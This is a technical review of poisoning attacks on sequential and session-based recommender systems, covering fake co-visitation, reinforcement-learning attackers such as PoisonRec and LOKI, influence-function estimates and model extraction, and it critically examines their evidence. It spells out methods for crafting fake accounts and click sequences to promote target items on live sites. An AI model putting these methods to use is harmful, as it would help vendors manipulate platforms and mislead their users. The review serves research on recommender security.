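# Poisoning sequential and session-based recommenders with fake interaction sequences

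## How next-item recommenders learn from order, and what a fake sequence changes

A recommender system chooses which few items from a catalogue of products, films or songs to show a user. A sequential recommender does this by predicting the user's next item from their earlier items, in order. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BERT4Rec*, give the example of someone who buys a Nintendo Switch and soon afterwards its controllers, though they would not normally buy console accessories. A session-based recommender is a sequential recommender that uses only the items from one short visit, often an anonymous one. Small shops and news sites need such systems because they seldom track visitors for long and many visitors come only once or twice, as Hidasi, Karatzoglou and colleagues pointed out in *Session-based Recommendations with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015).

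Operators train these models on logs of clicks and purchases, and retrain them as the logs grow. Anyone who can open an account can add to the logs, and data poisoning exploits this. The attacker registers a number of accounts, uses each to click through a chosen list of items (a fake sequence), and waits for the next retraining. Usually the aim is to make the retrained model (the victim model) recommend one particular item, the target item. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) surveys early attacks on recommenders, which used fake ratings whose order hardly mattered. An attacker of a sequential recommender must also choose the order of the items. The order can make the attack stronger, but it also leaves a pattern in the log that somebody may notice.

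### From a click history to training pairs

A next-item model learns from many training pairs. Each pair contains a prefix, which is the part of a history that comes before a given item, and the item itself, which the model should learn to predict. A history of $n$ items yields $n-1$ pairs. For example, *Neural Attentive Session-based Recommendation* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2017) cuts a session of four clicks, $[x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4]$, into the pairs $([x_1], x_2)$, $([x_1, x_2], x_3)$ and $([x_1, x_2, x_3], x_4)$.

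This multiplies the effect of a fake account, since one with 50 clicks adds 49 examples to the training set. It also limits where in the sequence the attacker can usefully place the target. Each time it follows another item, the model gets a training example that favours recommending the target. A target in first place is never the answer, so it only helps to predict what comes after it.

### What the models take from order

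Before neural networks, shops mostly relied on counting. The simplest method counts how often two items occur in the same session and ignores their order. A Markov chain takes limited account of order by estimating the probability of each next item given the last one. Engineers could condition on the last two or three items instead, but a catalogue of 10,000 items has a hundred million ordered pairs and a trillion ordered triples, and almost none of them occur in the log.

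GRU4Rec, the model of Hidasi and colleagues, avoids the explosion by compressing the session into a fixed-size vector, the hidden state, which it updates after each click. The update $h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\hat{h}_t$ mixes the old state $h_{t-1}$ with a candidate state $\hat{h}_t$ that depends on the new click, and the network learns how large the gate $z_t$ should be. Since each update acts on the result of the previous one, "A then B" generally leaves a different state from "B then A". NARM, the model of Li and colleagues, keeps this recurrent summary and adds attention, a weighted sum over the states after each click, so that it can give little weight to a stray click on trousers during a search for shirts. In the sessions Li and colleagues inspected, the heaviest weights often fell near the end, though sometimes at the beginning or in the middle.

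SASRec, introduced by Kang and McAuley (2018) in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, uses attention instead of a recurrent state. Each position takes a weighted average of the items up to and including its own, with weights that depend on the items, and a mask blocks links to later items. Attention alone ignores an item's position, so SASRec adds a learned position vector to each item's vector. The model can then learn that controllers follow consoles and not the reverse. Without its attention blocks and position vectors, and with separate input and output vectors for items, SASRec reduces to a Markov chain. *Revisiting Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation Beyond the LLM Paradigm* (2025) calls SASRec the field's default starting point, and attackers also use it as a standard target.

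BERT4Rec is trained to predict an item from the items on both sides of it. Sun and colleagues argue for this because people do not click in a rigid order. Training hides random items in a history, turning $[v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5]$ into, say, $[v_1, \_, v_3, \_, v_5]$, and the model has to fill the gaps. To get a recommendation, they append a gap at the end. An item that comes after the target in a fake sequence can therefore also serve as a clue to the target during training, which it never does in SASRec or GRU4Rec. What the model learns from these later items probably carries over to its recommendations only in part, because nothing follows the gap when it recommends an item. The original results suggest that BERT4Rec predicts better than SASRec, but *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) found that publications disagree on this,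 and that BERT4Rec reaches its best performance only after long training.

Kang and McAuley removed the position vectors from SASRec and retrained it. On MovieLens-1M, a set of a million film ratings, a ranking score fell from 0.5905 to 0.5772; on Amazon's Beauty reviews it rose slightly, from 0.3142 to 0.3183. The stripped model still uses some information about order, although they describe it as one for which order does not matter. Its training pairs still run forwards in time, and it still computes its prediction at the place of the last item. The test therefore measures only the effect of exact positions, which is part of the effect of order.

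Klenitskiy, Volodkevich and colleagues (2024), in *Does It Look Sequential?*, shuffled the user histories given to already trained models. The share of users whose true next item made SASRec's top ten fell by 90% on the 30Music listening logs, by 59% on the larger MovieLens-20M and by 39% on Beauty, but by only 10% on reviews from the games shop Steam and by 2% on Yelp. The loss on Beauty does not contradict the earlier test, since shuffling usually changes which item comes last. Steam is also used to test attacks, for instance as one of three datasets in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021). Because shuffling had little effect on Steam, an attack that succeeds there is weak evidence that the order of its clicks mattered.

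### Ten fake sessions

Suppose that 100 real sessions pass through item A, that 60 of them go on to B and 40 to C, and that nobody has ever clicked on T. An attacker then adds ten fake sessions in which T follows A. T now accounts for ten of the 110 clicks that follow A, or 9.1%. A Markov chain, which ranks items by how often they follow A, puts B first, C second and T third. If the shop shows three suggestions, everyone who has just looked at A will see T. To move T into second place, the attacker would need 41 fake sessions in total.

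If the ten sessions are reversed, so that T comes first and A second, nothing follows A in any of them, and T gets no share of what comes after A. The attacker has instead trained the model to recommend A to people who are looking at T. A method that ignores order receives the same data in both cases. For example, the item-to-item similarity that Hidasi and colleagues use as a baseline divides the number of shared sessions by the square root of the product of the two items' session counts. Leaving out their correction for rare items, the similarity is $10/\sqrt{110 \times 10} \approx 0.30$ in either order.

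Trained neural models similarly depend on which item comes just before the target. In a warm-up test in *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), placing a popular item directly before the target raised the target's hit rate after that item by 43.3 percentage points, compared with 0.1 without the popular item.

T's share of A's successors also depends on how often A appears. In the Beauty data as Klenitskiy and colleagues prepared it, an average item has about 16 recorded successors, so ten fake sessions would make T nearly 40% of them. But few real users ever reach such an item. Strong patterns are also rare in this data. Among 11,147 items, there are only 443 pairs in which the second item directly follows the first at least five times and in at least a tenth of the first item's appearances. A dozen fake sessions would add "A then T" to that list. This takes the attacker little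 effort, but the list is short enough for a watchful operator to check.

Neural models do not store such counts. They represent each prefix and each item as a vector and score an item by how well the two vectors match, so a fake session has effects beyond the items in it. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, write out the update for a common training loss. Applied to the target, it reads

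$$e_T \leftarrow e_T + \alpha \sum \big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\, e_u .$$

Here $e_T$ is the target's vector, $e_u$ the vector of a prefix that the target followed, $\alpha$ the learning rate, $\sigma$ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\Delta$ the margin by which the model scores the target above some item the user did not choose. Each fake pair moves the target's vector towards that of the prefix before it. If another item A′ has a vector close to A's, the target's score rises after A′ as well, though no fake session contains A′. The movement is largest while the model gives the target a low score, and shrinks as $\Delta$ grows.

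Training on real data counteracts the fake sequences. For each real pair, the model also sees examples of items the user did not choose, and it moves their vectors away from the user's. This happens often to an obscure target item, which has few real clicks to offset it. Shared vectors let the attacker influence more recommendations, but these opposing updates make the result too complex to calculate by hand.

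### The attack as a two-level problem

What the attacker wants can nevertheless be written in one line. Let $X$ be the real histories, $Z$ the fake ones, $f_\theta$ the recommender with parameters $\theta$, $L_{\text{rec}}$ its training loss, and $E_T$ a measure of how prominently the target appears in a user's recommendations. In the formulation of Yue and colleagues, with the notation slightly changed, the attacker looks for

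$$Z^* = \arg\max_{Z} \sum_{x \in X} E_T\big(f_{\theta^*}(x)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{rec}}(f_\theta,\; X \cup Z).$$

The inner problem is the operator's ordinary retraining on real and fake data together. The outer problem is the attacker's choice of fake data, which the attacker can evaluate only after solving the inner problem. Wang and colleagues describe the standard procedure as alternating between training the model on the current mixture and adjusting the fake data.

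Neither step is easy. Items are discrete, with nothing halfway between one film and another, so the small continuous adjustments by which neural networks learn do not apply directly. The attacker also cannot try every possible sequence. With the 3,416 films in MovieLens-1M, for example, a single fake history of 200 items could take more than $10^{700}$ forms. Properly testing even one candidate requires retraining the victim model, which only its operator can do. An attacker with a local copy could try to calculate how changing the fake data would alter the trained parameters, but one exact method needs the second derivatives of the training loss, which Yue and colleagues judge too computationally demanding for recurrent and attention models. Zhao and colleagues add that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, and that the attacker cannot compute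 the quantity they want to maximise because they cannot see real users' recommendation lists.

Attackers approximate the victim with a local surrogate model that they can retrain at will. They also replace the yes-or-no outcome of whether the target item makes the recommendation list with a smooth score that responds to small changes. They may train the surrogate on histories that users have made public or, in model extraction, on the victim's outputs. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) takes this approach. It tests its fake sequences on a surrogate trained only on the observed interactions, then applies the same sequences to a victim that trains on the complete data. Attackers hope that sequences that mislead the surrogate will also mislead the victim.

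### Who attacks, with what knowledge and at what cost

Wang and colleagues separate attackers by motive. A competitor of the platform may want to make the platform's recommendations worse in general, while a vendor wants its own product recommended more often or a rival's less often. Most work on sequential recommenders studies a vendor promoting one item.

The attacker normally has black-box access, which means seeing the victim's recommendation lists but not its parameters or scores. Papers differ on what else the attacker can do or know. Yue and colleagues let the attacker submit any history and see the top 100 recommended items. In most experiments the attacker also knows the type of model, but never has real data. Zhao and colleagues allow some real data because Amazon and eBay customers publish reviews that reveal part of their histories. They also object that repeated querying makes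 an attacker easier to detect. This objection is reasonable, since the obvious way to submit a history on a live site is to click through it.

Researchers describe an attack's size by its fake-user budget, the number of fake users as a percentage of real ones, which is customarily 1%. Yue and colleagues used 60 fake users on MovieLens-1M, 402 on Beauty and 3,345 on Steam. Registering and maintaining 3,345 accounts is a lot for one vendor. The percentage can also understate the attack's size, because it is based on users rather than clicks. The average Beauty customer in their data has nine interactions, while the models accept up to 50. If every fake user had 50 interactions, a 1% budget would supply more than 5% of the clicks.

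Profile pollution is a different attack that often appears in the same papers. The attacker adds or changes items in a real user's history, which changes that user's recommendations at once, without retraining. If $x$ is the history and $z$ the added items, the attacker maximises $E_T(f([x; z]))$ with the model held fixed. Pollution is far easier to optimise because there is no inner problem. But the attacker needs a way into somebody else's account. Yue and colleagues assume malware on the user's device, and cite earlier work that forged web requests to plant views on YouTube, Amazon and Google Search. Each successful attack also affects only one user, whereas a poisoned model may recommend the target to users the attacker has never touched. Papers still cover both attacks, as in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026).

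### Measuring success, and a trap in the numbers

Two scores, HR@K and NDCG@K, recur in this literature. HR@K, the hit ratio, is the share of users whose top K recommendations contain a given item. It measures accuracy when that item is the one each user really chose next, and exposure when it is the target. NDCG@K also depends on the item's rank in the list. When there is a single item to look for, each user contributes $1/\log_2(r+1)$ if the item is at rank $r \le K$ and 0 otherwise, and NDCG@K is the average over users. First place earns 1, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29. In the example above, a user who has just looked at A contributes 1 to the target's HR@10 and 0.5 to its NDCG@10.

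Neither score means much until one knows how many items took part in the ranking. To save computing time, many researchers rank the item of interest against 100 others drawn at random, not against the whole catalogue. Dallmann, Zoller and Hotho (2021), in *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation*, scored the same trained models both ways. SASRec's HR@10 on Beauty was 0.036 against the full catalogue and 0.420 against 100 items drawn uniformly. Drawing popular items more often makes the competition harder, and gave 0.241. Their HR@10 figures for MovieLens-1M show that the order of the models changes too:

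| Model | Full catalogue | 100 items, drawn by popularity | 100 items, drawn uniformly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.224 | 0.628 | 0.768 |
| NARM | 0.202 | 0.628 | 0.764 |
| SASRec | 0.185 | 0.656 | 0.798 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.160 | 0.663 | 0.763 |

BERT4Rec comes last when the models are scored against all items and first when they are scored against items sampled by popularity. Krichene and Rendle had already warned in 2020 that sampled scores are inconsistent with full ones and advised avoiding sampling where possible, according to *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022).

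The inflation occurs because an item ranked too low for any shopper to see can still outrank most of a random sample. This version of Beauty has 54,542 items, so an item the model ranks 5,000th is still above about 91% of the catalogue. On average, only nine of 100 random items will outrank it, and it lands in the top ten of the sampled list more often than not.

This is a serious matter for attacks because Yue and colleagues, among others, score theirs against 100 uniformly drawn items. If poisoning lifted a Beauty product from 20,000th place to 4,000th, its sampled HR@10 would climb from practically zero to about 0.8, but no customer would see the product in a list of ten.

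## Fake co-visits and reinforcement-learning attackers, 2017 to 2020

In 2017, popular sites picked the suggestions beside an item by counting co-visits, which are pairs of items that the same user visits close together. An attacker could therefore get an item recommended by faking co-visits, without having to fool a neural network. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, worked out how best to use a limited number of fake co-visits, and tried their method on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. In 2020, two groups used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. Their agents could compose whole fake sequences, but needed far more feedback than a live site gives.

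### Fake co-visits

A site of this kind keeps two sorts of counts: the number of views $w_i$ of each item $i$, and the number of co-visits $w_{ij}$ of each pair. To fill the list beside item $i$, it ranks the other items by similarity and drops those below a popularity threshold. A common measure, which Yang and colleagues illustrate with YouTube, divides the co-visits by the product of the two view counts:

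$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_i\, w_j}.$$

Since $w_i$ is the same for every candidate on $i$'s page, the ranking depends only on $w_{ij}/w_j$, the co-visits as a share of the candidate's views. This favours items with few views. Suppose the last video in a popular video's list has 3,000 views and 60 co-visits with the popular one, a share of 2%. A target with 500 views and no co-visits needs only 11 fake co-visits to overtake it, because 11/511 is 2.2%. A target with no views would need just one, which is presumably a reason to have a popularity threshold.

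The attacker wants to raise the probability that a random visitor to the site sees the target. Yang and colleagues call the items whose lists the attacker tries to enter anchor items. Good anchors have many visitors and weak competition. Yang and colleagues treat choosing the anchors and the number of fake co-visits for each as a constrained linear optimisation problem. The choices affect one another because every fake co-visit also adds a view to the target, which lowers the target's share at all the other anchors. If the attacker in the example made 11 co-visits at each of five such anchors, the target's share at each would be 11/555, just under 2%, and it would enter none of the five lists. With 12 at each, it would enter all of them.

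An insider could read view and co-visit counts from the site's database. An outsider can see view counts but not co-visits on YouTube, and only the recommendation lists on Amazon or eBay. Yang and colleagues estimate the missing counts by adding a new item and giving it co-visits with an anchor item until it appears in the anchor's recommendation list. The number of co-visits needed gives a lower bound on the counts for the items already there. Sites can make such estimates harder by rounding the counts they publish, such as by showing 3,827 views as "3500+" or "2000+".

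In the live tests, Yang and colleagues repeatedly viewed the selected items in one browser session, waited 48 to 72 hours, and then checked the recommendations. They repeated this for about 21 days, which leaves time for seven to ten rounds. That was enough because they mostly needed to see whether a list had changed.

None of this depends on the order of the two visits. Against a recommender that uses longer histories, a fake session of three items can also influence a small group of visitors more strongly than a pair can. Suppose that 1,000 real visitors went on from a tripod to something else, and that only 50 of them had looked at a certain camera just before the tripod. Ten fake sessions of camera, tripod, target make the target 17% of what follows the camera and tripod together, but only 1% of what follows the tripod in general. Ten sessions with only the tripod and the target would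 be diluted by the choices of all 1,000 visitors. They would also train the model on a one-item prefix, whereas many real visitors reach the tripod with a longer history, which a recurrent or attention model turns into a different vector.

### Trial and error on the live system

Longer sequences give the attacker many more options, and rules of thumb such as "put the target next to something popular" cover few of them. *PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) instead uses an agent to search for good sequences. It models an attack as a Markov decision process, in which the agent picks an action at each step and moves to a new state that depends only on the old state and the action. For a fake sequence, the natural state is the list of items clicked so far, and the action is the next click.

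PoisonRec's agent injects its sequences into the recommender and receives a reward based on what an outsider can observe, such as how often the target appears in recommendations. It adjusts its strategy so that choices followed by high rewards become more likely. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the recommender or knowledge of its type, because the agent learns only from the reward.

With thousands of items to choose from at every step, the agent would try most of them rarely or never. Song and colleagues therefore arrange the items at the tips of what they call a Biased Complete Binary Tree, and the agent reaches an item by going left or right at each fork. For a catalogue of 12,101 items, this replaces one choice among 12,101 with at most 14 two-way choices. What the agent learns at a fork also applies to every item beyond it, which helps if neighbouring items have similar effects. A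 tree can also favour the target items. If its first fork separates them from all the others, the agent learns how often to click a target before it has learned anything about the rest of the catalogue.

Song and colleagues tested PoisonRec on eight widely used recommendation algorithms and four datasets, and report good attack performance on various systems. An experimenter can retrain a test system as often as the agent requires, but on a live site the operator decides when to retrain. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) write in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* that a single retraining takes a few hours to days. If the site retrained daily, collecting 1,000 rewards would take nearly three years. The attacker also does not know when retraining happens, so cannot tell whether a poor reward means that the sequences were bad or that the model has not yet been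 trained on them. Unsuccessful trial sequences also stay in the log, where they make later rewards harder to interpret and give the operator more fake data to find.

*Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review of attacks and defences, lists low data efficiency and unstable learning as general weaknesses of reinforcement-learning attacks. Low data efficiency matters more here, because an attacker who gets only ten trials in three weeks cannot use an agent that needs thousands.

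### LOKI's simulator

LOKI, a system by Zhang and colleagues, does its trial and error on the attacker's own computer and sends only the finished sequences to the real site. It uses a simulator that stands in for the victim recommender, an estimator that predicts how a fake sequence would affect the simulator, and an agent that generates the sequences.

The simulator consists of several recommenders trained on the same data. Let $\text{rank}_m(i)$ be the place of item $i$ in the list that model $m$ produces for a given user, and $w_m$ the weight of that model. With $M$ models, the simulator scores the item by

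$$\text{score}(i) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\text{rank}_m(i),$$

and recommends the items with the highest scores. The minus sign is there because a good place is a small number. For example, if three equally weighted models put an item in 2nd, 5th and 11th place, its score is −6, and it loses to an item that all three put in 4th place. An item does well only if the models roughly agree on it. Using several models is meant to help the fake sequences carry over to a victim of unknown type. Ideally the weights would make the simulator resemble the victim, but Zhang and colleagues give no procedure for finding such weights, and they assign the corresponding weights in the agent's reward by hand.

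### Estimating the effect of a fake click without retraining

Retraining even the simulator after each trial would take too long, so LOKI uses an influence function, a statistical tool that estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example were given slightly more weight.

Let $z_1, \dots, z_N$ be the real training examples and $L(z;\theta)$ the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on example $z$. Ordinary training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss. Now add a fake example $z_\delta$ with a small weight $\epsilon$:

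$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i;\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_\delta;\theta).$$

At a minimum the gradient (the vector of slopes) is zero. The real data's gradient is zero at $\hat\theta$ and, near that point, grows in proportion to the distance moved, at a rate given by the Hessian $H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla^2_\theta L(z_i;\hat\theta)$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The new minimum is where this growth cancels the pull of the fake example:

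$$H(\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta) + \epsilon\,\nabla_\theta L(z_\delta;\hat\theta) \approx 0 .$$

Solving for the change in the parameters gives $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_\delta;\hat\theta)$. The attacker cares about the parameters only because they determine the score $f(u,T;\hat\theta)$ that the model gives target $T$ for user $u$. Adding one example to $N$ others corresponds to $\epsilon \approx 1/N$, so the score changes by about

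$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta f(u,T;\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_\delta;\hat\theta).$$

$\nabla_\theta L$ and the minus sign give the direction in which the fake example pushes the parameters. $H^{-1}$ shrinks this push where the real data constrain the parameters tightly and enlarges it where they do not. $\nabla_\theta f$ measures how the target's score responds to each parameter. The attacker adds up the resulting score changes over all the training examples in a fake history.

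A model with one parameter shows how accurate the approximation is. Suppose the model learns the average of 100 numbers, which is 3, and an attacker adds the number 13. With half the squared distance as the loss, $H$ is 1, and the formula predicts that the average will rise by 10/100 = 0.1. It actually rises by 0.099, to 313/101. If the attacker adds seven 13s, the formula predicts a rise of 0.70, and the actual rise is 0.65. LOKI's main experiment has about the same ratio of fake to real actions, seven per hundred, so the approximation looks safe by this measure.

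The formula may be much less accurate for an obscure target. In that experiment, if each fake account clicked on a target once, every target would gain about 34 interactions, while the average item has 12 real ones. In the toy example, adding 34 fake values to 12 real ones makes the formula predict a rise of 28, but the true rise is 7. The error may be smaller for a recommender, which also learns about an item from users who did not choose it. The agent also mostly needs to know which of two fake sequences is better, and the formula can rank them correctly even when it overestimates both. However, Zhang and colleagues do not compare their estimates with actual retraining.

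The Hessian is also very large. A model with 50 numbers for each of 12,101 items has about 600,000 parameters, so its Hessian has more than 360 billion entries. LOKI approximates $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L$ without constructing this matrix, by repeatedly computing the product of the Hessian and a vector. Each product takes about as much computation as a few gradient calculations.

### An agent that chooses groups of items

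LOKI's agent chooses a group of items rather than a single item, and the program then draws an item at random from that group. One group contains all the target items. Another contains every item already chosen by the target users, the people whose recommendations the attacker wants to change. The K-means algorithm sorts the remaining items into groups of similar items, using features obtained by factorising the data into a small number of components.

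Choosing groups instead of individual items makes the search much smaller. There are about $10^{61}$ ways to fill 15 places from 12,101 items, but only about $10^{16}$ group sequences with, say, ten clusters and the two special groups. Zhang and colleagues argue that nothing important is lost, since a fake sequence does not have to follow one exact pattern to work. This fits how neural recommenders generalise between items with similar vectors. Grouping also means that LOKI learns only coarse order. The agent can learn that a target should come after something the target users like, but which liked item comes before which target is left to chance.

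To choose a group, the agent estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each possible action $a$ in the current state $s$, which here is the series of groups chosen so far. The value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and chooses well afterwards. In standard Q-learning, training moves the estimate towards

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a'),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward just received, $s_{t+1}$ the next state, and $\gamma$ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. LOKI's reward is the weighted average of the estimated changes $\Delta f$ over all the pairs of target user and target item. An action that brings little reward by itself can therefore still get a high value if it sets up a profitable next step. For example, picking an item that the target users like pays off when a target follows it.

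A recurrent network like the one in GRU4Rec takes the groups chosen so far as input, and a final layer turns its hidden state into one value per group. The agent usually picks the group with the highest value, but sometimes picks one at random in case another group is better. It stores each step in a memory and trains on samples from it, so it can use the same experience more than once.

### The Beauty experiment

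Zhang and colleagues tested LOKI on a version of Amazon's Beauty reviews with 22,363 users, 12,101 items and 146,031 actions. They fixed 20 target items and 20 target users. In the main test, they added fake users equal to 3% of the real ones, three times the customary 1%. This came to about 671 fake accounts, or more than 30 for every target user. Each had 15 actions, more than twice the real users' average of 6.5, for a total of about 10,000 fake actions.

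Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on two recommenders, BPRMF and FPMC. BPRMF learns a vector for each user and each item and ignores the order of interactions. FPMC adds a Markov chain, so its score for an item depends on both the user's long-term taste and the last item they chose. For comparison, they also tried a random attack, which mixes target items with random items, and a "popular" attack, which pairs target items with popular ones.

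Averaged over the two victims, LOKI raised the display rate by more than eight times compared with the better of these attacks. The display rate is the share of target users whose ten recommendations include the targets. LOKI's display rate against FPMC reached 0.055. LOKI also outperformed the other attacks with budgets of 0.5% and 1%, and with 5 or 10 actions per fake user.

Whether 0.055 is a good display rate depends on how it is averaged over the 20 targets. If it covers all 400 pairs of user and target, then 22 pairs succeeded, and about one in ten recommendations shown to these users was a promoted item, which might satisfy a vendor. Under this reading the rate could never exceed 0.5, because each user's ten recommendations can include at most half of the targets. If instead a user counts once as soon as any target appears, the attack reached about one of the 20 users. The definition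 allows either reading, though the phrase "averaged display rate" suggests the first.

The factor of eight is less impressive than it sounds, because the attacks used for comparison were weak. The "popular" attack is a variant of fake co-visitation that omits choosing the best anchors, the step on which Yang and colleagues spent most of their effort. It also does not use the target users' preferences, even though the attacker in this experiment knows their full histories. LOKI reserves a group of items for that knowledge, at most about 130 because 20 users chose six or seven each. A simple script that alternated random items from this group with random targets would place a target after each item in the group about 35 times. Zhang and colleagues did not try such a script, so it is unclear how much of LOKI's advantage comes from the learned sequences and how much from knowing what the target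 users like.

BPRMF trains on separate user-item pairs, so shuffling LOKI's fake histories would leave its training data unchanged. Any advantage LOKI has against BPRMF must therefore come from the choice of items. The order of the clicks could have helped only against FPMC, and Zhang and colleagues did not shuffle the fake histories to test whether it did.

The test of whether the attack transfers to an unknown model is also weak. Zhang and colleagues say that they leave one model out of the simulator to serve as the victim, but also that the simulator aggregates all the methods, and they name only two methods. Unless they used others, the simulator either included a model of the same type as the victim, trained on the same histories, or consisted of a single model, with nothing to average.

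The abstract mentions four victim models and two datasets, but the preprint and the published conference version both report experiments with two models and one dataset. *LOKI*, a longer journal version by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), again refers to four models, now on multiple datasets, and adds an analysis of which users and items are most vulnerable.

### Are models that learn order better easier to poison?

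LOKI's advantage over the other attacks was larger against FPMC than against BPRMF. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to FPMC being the more advanced model. A more advanced model learns more complicated patterns in user behaviour, which makes it more accurate, but it also learns those that an attacker plants. If they are right, operators who improve their sequential recommenders also make them easier to attack.

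Two victim models are little evidence for this, and they differ more specifically in how fake users affect real ones. BPRMF learns each user's taste separately, so a fake user's taste affects real users only indirectly, through the item vectors. FPMC also learns how well one item follows another, for all users. A fake step from item A to the target therefore directly raises the target's score for any real user who has just chosen A. This would make FPMC easier to poison even if its patterns were no more complicated than pairs of items.

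Yue and colleagues provide a better test, though they ran their experiments for another purpose. They poisoned NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec, which all use order, on another version of Beauty. The accuracy column below gives each model's NDCG@10 for the user's true next item before the attack. The other columns give the NDCG@10 of the target items before and after poisoning. "Middle" targets come from the middle three fifths of the catalogue by popularity, and "unpopular" ones from the bottom fifth. As in all their experiments, they ranked each item against 100 randomly drawn ones.

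| Victim | Accuracy | Middle targets, before and after | Unpopular targets, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 0.356 | 0.023, 0.217 | 0.002, 0.086 |
| SASRec | 0.344 | 0.030, 0.309 | 0.009, 0.235 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.349 | 0.027, 0.135 | 0.002, 0.036 |

A model's accuracy does not predict how easy it is to poison. The three models are almost equally accurate, with SASRec slightly behind the other two, but poisoning raised the middle targets by 0.279 in SASRec and 0.108 in BERT4Rec. For the unpopular targets, SASRec's gain was more than six times BERT4Rec's. SASRec was also the most affected on MovieLens-1M. On Steam, where order matters little, the effects were small, and NARM's targets gained slightly more than SASRec's.

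Each attack used a surrogate of the same type as its victim, but some surrogates were closer copies than others. The closeness of the copy is unlikely to explain the differences, since Yue and colleagues got comparable results when they designed the fake histories using the victim itself instead of a surrogate.

The way the models train may matter more. On the Beauty dataset, Yue and colleagues hid 60% of the items while training BERT4Rec. So when BERT4Rec learns to predict a hidden target item, the item just before it is also hidden more often than not, which makes the planted link between the two harder to learn. This would explain why BERT4Rec resists better than SASRec, although nobody has isolated it as the cause. It does not explain the gap between SASRec and NARM, because both learn from prefixes with no hidden items.

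None of this refutes the narrower claim that a model that uses the order of interactions is easier to poison than one that ignores it. All three of these victim models use order, and BPRMF and FPMC provide only one comparison between the two kinds of model.

### Objections to LOKI

Yue and colleagues raise two objections to LOKI. One is that the attacker must have all the data on which the victim trains. Zhang and colleagues openly assume that their attacker can read every user's full activity history. LOKI needs these histories to train the simulator, compute the Hessian, and find out what the target users have chosen. Yue and colleagues call the assumption fairly restrictive and think that clicks and views in particular would be very hard for an outsider to get.

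The assumption of full access to the data looks milder than it is because the Beauty dataset consists of public reviews. A shop's click log is private, and somebody who could read all of it would probably have easier ways to promote a product than registering 671 accounts. A partial collection of public histories might be enough to build a useful simulator, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much LOKI's performance declines when data are missing.

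The other objection is the amount of computation the Hessian requires, which Yue and colleagues think is impractical for deep networks even with computational tricks. They give no timings. LOKI's published victims are not evidence against this claim, because BPRMF and FPMC are both shallow models built from products of vectors. The derivation also assumes that training ends at a minimum around which the loss curves upwards in every direction, which seldom happens with deep networks.

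Zhang and colleagues answer neither objection in the abstract of the 2023 journal version. They still rely on the simulator and the influence function, and the main additions they mention are a study of vulnerable users and items and a test of whether anomaly detection can limit the damage.

Yue and colleagues also tried a reinforcement-learning attacker on deep recommenders, using a simple Q-learning agent with a recurrent network, modelled partly on LOKI. Its reward depended on how many targets reached the top of the list and how high they ranked. As a poisoning attack it did worse than their own method, and it occasionally backfired. They suggest that its fake histories contained the targets too rarely, and that it may also have failed because it treated the retrained model's parameters as independent of the fake data. LOKI uses an influence function to account for that dependence, so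 the failure is stronger evidence against simple agents like this one than against LOKI.

Other attacks have reused LOKI's structure in settings where order doesn't matter. *Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on News Recommendation System by Content Perturbation* (2022) describes an agent that alters news items, using an offline substitute for the victim and an influence estimator to avoid retraining. The agent's state is the set of viewed news after the changes, regardless of the order in which it makes them.

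Two attacks published in 2021 no longer needed complete data but still relied on a simulated recommender. *Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) built a surrogate that estimates which items a recommender has learned to treat as similar, and used it to design attacks. Yue and colleagues (2021) used no real histories and trained their surrogate on the target recommender's outputs for made-up ones.

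## Copying a recommender through its outputs, from 2021

Researchers had already used model extraction to copy image and text classifiers, but Yue and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt on a recommender. Recommenders look harder to copy because a shop's recommender accepts only histories made of the shop's own items, whereas an attacker can query an image classifier with photographs from anywhere. A recommender also usually returns a ranked list without scores, while many classifiers return a probability for each label.

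### Queries built from the victim's own lists

Yue and colleagues draw one item at random from the catalogue and submit it as a complete history. The victim returns its top 100 items. They add one of these at random to the history, submit it again, and repeat until the sequence has 200 items for MovieLens-1M or 50 for Steam and Beauty. This is autoregressive generation, in which a sequence is built one item at a time from the model's own predictions. They save every list, so a sequence of 50 items provides about 50 examples of what the victim recommends after a given history. Drawing evenly from the 100 items worked about as well as favouring those near the top.

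The method exploits what a next-item model learns. Such a model estimates the probability of each item given the items before it, and these estimates multiply together into the probability of a whole history:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = P(x_1)\prod_{t=2}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

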